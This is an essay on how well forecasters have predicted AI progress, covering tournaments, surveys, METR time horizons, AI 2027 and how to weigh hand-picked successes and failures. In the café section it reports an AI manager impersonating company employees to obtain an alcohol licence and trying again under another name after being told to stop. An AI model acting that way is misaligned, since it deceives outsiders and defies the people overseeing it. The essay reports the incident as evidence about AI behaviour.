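From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three outcomes are scores on benchmarks, standard tests for AI models.

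| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The same thing had happened in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, scores on MATH rose far above what experts and superforecasters expected. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the website Metaculus were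 the best calibrated. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

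The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall result came from the other subjects.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

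### Four months of argument

The XPT also tested whether participants could persuade each other. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

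Each side in the XPT had a reason to present its most convincing points, so the arguments were partly selected evidence. Students in a study by Brenner and colleagues shifted their judgments a good deal after reading one side of an unfamiliar legal dispute. Many XPT participants, by contrast, already had firm opinions and heard both sides.

The format may also explain why so few people changed their minds. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another found written comment threads a poor way to discuss complex topics, and a third wondered whether loyalty to a team had made people stubborn. One commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been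 typical.

Participants changed their forecasts so little that the tournament can't show whether persuasion helps or harms calibration. Their accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives no reason yet to prefer either side's estimates for 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the results with the organizers.

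| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
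| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two causes for this miss, based on explanations that a few dozen respondents volunteered. Some respondents did not extrapolate the trend in scores and argued instead that the tasks were hard, without showing how this led to a number. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Both arguments start from details of the case. But this is Epoch AI's guess from a small number of comments, and it did not compare the accuracy of people who extrapolated with that of people who didn't.

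The organizers had also given respondents an outdated score for Cybench. Respondents saw 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-year update. The median forecast was a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated score could account for half of the 20-point error.

The starting figure for revenue had the same problem because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have removed less than half of the error. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, but revenue then grew by a factor of 4.8.

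While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The announcement therefore seems to have made forecasts more accurate, though slightly too high. Epoch AI's analyst overestimated by more, expecting in May that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

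OpenAI chose to publicize this result, and o3 scored no higher than 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests. But a score on several hundred problems contains far more information than one success picked from 20 tries. Even the lower score was a large jump from 2%, so forecasters had good reason to react.

Forecasts of events other than benchmark scores were less accurate. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% each time. Many respondents doubted that models could devise new weapons and gave too little thought to how much models might help a novice produce known ones.

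### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The research organization METR estimates this horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters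 and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the experts' forecast.

Benchmark scores also rose much faster than the panel expected. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. The jump in the best single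 score therefore exaggerates how much more AI models could do as a group.

The median expert predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 75% by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected these forecasts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance of success by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter above 81%. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

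The forecasts were slightly less wrong than this suggests, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. A "yes" by the end of 2030 therefore required a published solution by about the end of 2028. Some panelists may have lowered their forecasts because of these rules. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

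### One forecaster and one prediction

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained his forecast for this question. He began with how long the problems had been open, which was about 100 years on average. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years, which implies about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved in a given five-year period. Counting only from 2000 gives one solution in 25 years and a five-year chance of about 18%, but Mayland thought this ignored most of the problems' history.

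He then considered an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland called this the biggest influence on his final forecast of 40% for 2030. The median superforecaster gave 20.5%. If the Clay institute accepts the solution in time, Mayland will score 0.36 on this question and the median forecast will score 0.63.

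A prediction by an executive with a product to promote is close to a hand-picked case, and here it improved a forecast. The institute published the interview before anyone had solved the problem, so it did not choose Mayland because he turned out to be right. But executives make many predictions, and a forecaster can't tell from one success how much weight to give the next. Todd offers a rough correction based on the past 18 months, when things that the heads of AI companies said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. A forecaster could use a record like this as a base rate for such statements, but would need to count failed predictions as carefully as successful ones.

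### Base rates of levels and base rates of growth

A base rate can describe how high something has been or how fast it has changed. Mayland's 4% assumes that people will solve problems at the same rate as in the past, and the no-change rule makes a similar assumption about a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Trend extrapolation assumes instead that the rate of growth will stay the same:

forecast = current value × (yearly growth factor)^(number of years)

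The choice matters much more for a quantity that grows quickly than for one that barely changes. In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate of 34% to 91.4%. Over five years, the top of the experts' range would multiply spending by 2.4, while Epoch AI's range would multiply it by 4 to 26.

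Extrapolating a trend also involves choosing a scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, continuing the trend could mean adding two points in the next period or doubling again. After four more periods, the first method gives 12% and the second gives 64%. Todd admits to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as if it matched one from 10% to 12%, when progress on benchmarks was closer to steady doubling. But doubling can't continue up to 100%, and progress usually slows near the top. Some AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too high because they expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising steeply until they were almost at the ceiling.

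Forecasters must also decide which years to count. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the newer one, and the newer one continued. Forecasters face the same problem when they choose a reference class for the missile question.

### Did base rates cause the misses?

Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates and made the largest errors about AI, so base rates may have caused those errors. The AI Digest survey allows a simple check against a no-change forecast, which repeats each starting figure. The median respondent was closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast on six of the seven measures in the table. This holds with the higher starting figures that respondents saw after o3, or with the corrected ones for Cybench and revenue. A forecaster who relied entirely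 on past levels would therefore have made much larger errors about AI than the median respondent.

Public concern was the exception. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major political issue within the year. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem hardly changed, so a forecast of about 0.4% would have been far better than 2%.

The survey's forecasters had moved away from past levels, and where they missed on AI, they usually hadn't moved far enough. The same is true of the Millennium Prize question, where the median forecast of about 20% was well above Mayland's historical rate of 4%. Anchoring on old levels could explain this pattern, but so could reasoning about the particular case. Some XPT teams knew that AI spending had been rising fast but argued that it could not keep rising that fast for many more years. They rejected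 the base rate of growth because of this argument, and so expected less growth than a forecaster who simply continued the trend would have.

The evidence therefore counts against using past levels to forecast AI capabilities, but not against base rates in general. Using past growth rates would have helped in many cases, though not always enough, as the revenue forecasts show. A growth rate is also an average of past experience, and it can change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group known for expecting rapid progress was surprised by METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

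None of these studies randomly assigned forecasters to use levels or growth rates, so the cause of the errors remains uncertain. The superforecasters may have erred because they knew less about AI than the specialists did. If so, they seem to have caught up. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

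Forecasters who work from detailed scenarios have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI systems that take over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare its measurable predictions with events and estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. Both had worked on the scenario, so they were grading themselves, but they still found it too fast.

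A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on its subject as on its method. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took steady trends seriously predicted AI capabilities well but did much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not.

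### How much a few outcomes can show

A handful of related events gives only a rough idea of a forecaster's calibration. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If those probabilities were well calibrated and the outcomes were independent, all four would happen about once in 32,000 attempts. But faster progress in language models could cause all four. In the extreme case, where the least likely outcome never happens without the others, the chance of all four is 2.3%, or about one in 43. The same assumption raises the chance implied by the domain experts' forecasts from about one in 500 to one in 12, which would not be very surprising.

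The repeated errors are stronger evidence. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the XPT and again in LEAP, even though by then they had earlier misses to learn from. But all of these forecasts cover the same few years of unusually fast progress.

Scoring forecasts early also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A question about when AI will win a mathematical gold medal can be resolved in 2025 only if AI has won by then. If forecasters had been too optimistic, the question would still be open. Similarly, a forecast of a benchmark score in 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but in October it was too soon to tell. Benchmark questions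 with a fixed date that has passed do not have this problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a full scoring of LEAP. Todd's comparison is more recent than the institute's updates, but Todd chose which forecasts to include and had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. A full scoring would include every question whose date had passed, whether or not the result was interesting.

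The most direct evidence about calibration comes from the AI Digest survey, where respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. About 77% of the 906 ranges did, but the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. The ranges covered only seven outcomes, and everyone who gave a range for revenue was forecasting the same number, so one year of extraordinary growth made many of them wrong together. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study, which compared forecasts from four platforms with results on about one million questions and contracts. It found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

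## How AI timeline arguments combine trends and demonstrations

Arguments about when AI will reach human level usually combine a trend in test scores with recent successes and failures. Companies hand-pick many of the successes to promote their products, and skeptics hand-pick many of the failures. None of the work below compares the calibration of forecasts made with and without such cases, but it does show how forecasters use them and often what a reader would need to know to weigh them properly.

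### METR's time-horizon trend

Many of these arguments start from METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time:

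probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, tested in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, which puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks. But the rough figure explains how one person can call GPT-5 capable of two-hour tasks while another finds it unreliable on short ones.

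A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company picked one such task at random and retried it 20 times, it would get at least one success about two-thirds of the time. If it tried 20 different tasks, it would almost certainly have a success to publish.

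The horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that, according to Wiblin's July 2026 review for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gives a more gradual fall in the doubling time, from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest figure, about 3.6 months, and attributes it to The Information. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold at four months and tenfold at 3.6.

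### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026), in a note on its modeling assumptions, estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

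The same proportional increase in task length is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this easy stretch cannot explain the fast growth since then.

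METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with precise instructions and results that a computer can check. The people doing them start with no knowledge of the project. Wiblin suggests that an experienced employee might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take that employee an hour.

By 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results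 were worse on tasks that need judgment. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A change of mood in two months

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own.) Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Many others changed their minds as quickly. Forecasts had been moving the other way: over 2025, the date that forecasters on Metaculus expected for artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell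 happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

Measured progress was much steadier. METR published a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August. About four and a half months later, it added Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind much of the December excitement, with a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every four months would have raised the horizon to just under five hours in that time.

Wiblin's explanation is that models became less likely to make a mistake at each step, until giving them a whole project was quicker than doing it yourself. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. It succeeds 13% of the time if each step is 98% reliable, 37% of the time at 99%, and 61% at 99.5%. Steady improvement can therefore make a product useful quite suddenly. The stories that programmers told in December were evidence about usefulness, even though the trend had not changed.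 The October pessimists had made the opposite mistake, treating unimpressive products as a sign that progress was slowing.

Sticking to the older trend would not have worked well either. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because growth might have sped up. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). Continuing the four-month trend from five hours in December would have given about 34 hours by November, close to the reported working week, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

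### Seven pieces of evidence

Wiblin's July review sets trends beside striking cases and describes how each changed his own forecast.

| Evidence | Main weakness | Effect on Wiblin's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Growth rates cover only a few months | AGI sooner |
| METR's time horizon | Clean software tasks | None, since it grew as expected |
| Mythos's jump above Anthropic's own trend | Very few data points | Sooner |
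| Anthropic's faster work with AI | Staff impressions and selected decisions | Sooner |
| AI-run shops and similar tests | Few businesses, hard to compare | Later |
| OpenAI's unit-distance result | Unknown number of attempts | Unclear |
| Cost of AI relative to human labor | One analysis of one benchmark | Sooner |

Altogether, Wiblin moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier. He avoided one kind of double counting by giving no extra weight to the time horizon, which had grown at the rate he already expected. But several of the other items may share a cause. Better coding agents would raise revenue and speed up Anthropic's research, so higher revenue and faster research are not fully independent reasons to expect AGI sooner.

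Trends can be hand-picked too. Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annual rate of 8,400% over five and a half months, and Wiblin calculates that at this rate it would equal current world output in early 2028. Anthropic was the fastest-growing company over an exceptional period. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew at 700% over six months, which would delay the same absurd result by about two years. The choice of company and months can change an extrapolation as much as the choice of reference class can.

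Anthropic's study of research decisions clearly shows the effect of selecting cases. When its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. When they thought they had chosen well, it did so 20% of the time. If these were the only two kinds of decision and one in ten was a mistake, Mythos would suggest a better direction about 24% of the time overall. Researchers don't know in advance which decisions will turn out badly, so the overall rate is a better guide to how much the model could help. AI systems judged which direction was better, which adds some uncertainty to the 64% and 20% figures.

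### Mathematical breakthroughs

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin reports three reasons mathematicians gave for why no human had done it: most believed the conjecture, so few were trying to disprove it; the disproof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics; and it was very laborious. OpenAI did not say how much computing it had used on other open problems, so Wiblin could not tell how impressed to be. He also noted that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not arrived.

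Two months after that review, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The solution shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which settles that AI can solve a problem this hard. Anyone who had thought this unlikely should have changed their mind, however OpenAI chose the problem.

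Estimating a success rate requires knowing how many problems of similar difficulty OpenAI attempted with similar effort. The 10,000 agents do not count as 10,000 attempts, because they worked on the same problem. A common way to estimate a rate from very few results is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With this method, one success in one attempt gives a rate of 67%, and one success in 20 attempts gives 9%.

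To forecast whether an AI company will announce another famous proof within a year, a forecaster can count past announcements, because companies will presumably keep trying many problems and publishing the successes. Forecasting whether AI will solve a particular problem also requires counting the failed attempts. Neither count helps much in predicting how soon AI could manage a research department, so Wiblin assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and pays more attention to how well it handles messy practical work.

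### Shops that lose money

Failures need the same scrutiny as successes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and replaced the fresh tomatoes in sandwiches with canned ones. The staff display its odd purchases on a "shelf of shame", though Wiblin thought everything listed there sounded reasonable.

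People are more likely to repeat such stories because they are entertaining. If a manager places 1,000 orders and gets 1% of them wrong, at least one funny story is almost certain. If the manager gets only 0.1% wrong, the chance is still 63%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, roughly the same as for a success picked from 20 tries, so one silly order is very weak evidence that a manager is bad.

The bank balances are more informative because they reflect the combined effect of all the decisions. The café went from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. That is a poor record, but Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also fail within a few years. A fair comparison would need more than two AI-run businesses, and would measure their losses against the early losses of similar businesses run by people.

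One incident at the café matters even without a comparison. The AI manager impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol license, and after the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. This shows that such a system can behave deceptively, just as a proof produced by an AI system shows that it can solve a problem. How often it would behave deceptively is again unknown.

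In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, many models each run a vending machine business, starting with $500. A year before Wiblin's review, models finished with about $1,000, and by July 2026 they finished with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. From the same data, a skeptic can cite the remaining gap and an optimist can argue that another year of tenfold growth would close it. The growth rate is at least as relevant to a forecast as the gap. But winning depends partly on odd strategies, such as talking suppliers into nearly free stock, so the score may not reflect skill at running a real business.

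### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

The scenario *AI 2027* turns a trend into a story, which makes it vivid and provides many predictions to check. Its authors estimate that 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

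They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace, though such judgments are harder to check than numbers. One of these predictions was that the agents of 2025 would look impressive in cherry-picked examples but be unreliable in practice. They also admitted some misses. For example, the race between the leading American companies was closer than the story had suggested.

Critics have concentrated on the model behind the dates. It allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take

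4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one minute or one hour. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, this happens after 80 months. The date therefore depends mainly on the assumed rate of acceleration, which is very hard to estimate precisely from a few years of data.

In August 2025, a commenter in the *tdko's Shortform* thread pointed out that the accelerating curve implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would catch up in time. None did, and even the Mythos estimate of May 2026 was only about three hours. Wiblin's January review says the original model also left out the tendency for improvements to become harder to find. Including it moved the forecast dates back by one to two years. METR's doubling time has still become shorter,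 as the accelerating curve assumed, so the critics have a better case against the dates than against acceleration.

### When most of the evidence is confidential

The best recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

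This evidence is selected, but unusually, METR's researchers saw the material before Anthropic removed it, so readers can learn something from their conclusion that they can't learn from the remaining evidence. Anthropic said it removed the material to avoid helping competitors. If the most valuable secrets are also the best signs of acceleration, the published evidence may look weaker than the full set. Readers can't check this, and METR stressed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

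Readers can test METR's published chart by redrawing it with different subsets of models, as dprkay (2026) did in *dprkay's Shortform*. One version fitted a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Wiblin, who had seen only two months of progress after the jump, thought the old rate had returned. The later data favor some lasting acceleration, but its size depends on which models are included.

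Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same report to derive a much larger effect on researchers. More computing power also improves models, so doubling overall progress would require software improvements to come two or three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter about equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor, and perhaps ten times once the easy ideas are used up. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But each step adds an assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion of progress will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

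### Cases and benchmarks both miss things

The best argument for paying attention to selected cases is that they are available sooner than benchmark results. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models. On its page, METR listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A forecaster who looked only at that page in the summer of 2026 could not have told whether progress had continued. Programmers were using new models every day, and a striking project could show abilities that the benchmark's tasks were too short to measure.

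Benchmarks also involve selection, though usually without any intent to mislead. Benchmark developers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check. These tasks are also easier to train AI on, because a model can make many attempts and learn automatically from the ones that work. Benchmarks built from them therefore overrepresent what AI does best. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

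Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

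These results are compatible with real benchmark progress. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from a different index, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately chose long, messy tasks. A large gap today is also weak evidence about whether it will close. Wiblin thinks one of the biggest obstacles to forecasting AI's effects is the lack of a good way to compare progress on clean and messy tasks. The benchmark trend is good evidence about work that resembles the benchmark, but a forecast about other work needs a separate estimate of the difference.

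### A forecast worked through

Suppose the question is whether METR will report a public model with a 50% time horizon of at least 500 hours, about 12 working weeks, by the end of November 2027. The starting point is 40 hours in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, the central forecast is

40 × 2³ = 320 hours

Reaching 500 hours would take 3.64 doublings instead of three. Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, but the result was near the top of that range, so a standard deviation of one doubling seems safer. With a bell curve of that width centered on three doublings, the probability of reaching 500 hours is 26%.

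Other choices of trend give very different answers. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 38%, seven months gives 3%, and assuming no change gives practically zero. A forecaster could call any of these the outside view. Kokotajlo's objection to the phrase applies here, since "the outside view" could mean any of these four trends. Others can check and dispute a more specific description, such as "METR's horizon, doubling every four months".

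Now suppose a company announces that an unreleased model has completed a 500-hour task. Assume the model succeeds at 20% of such tasks if the threshold will be reached in time, and at 5% if it won't. Assume also that the company tried 20 different tasks and would have announced a success if at least one succeeded. The success rates and this selection rule are all guesses. Under these assumptions, the best-of-20 formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the forecast from 26% to 35%.

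| Assumed selection rule | Likelihood ratio | 26% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One task, chosen in advance | 4.0 | 58% |
| Any success from 20 tasks | 1.54 | 35% |
| Either of these, equally likely | 1.72 | 38% |
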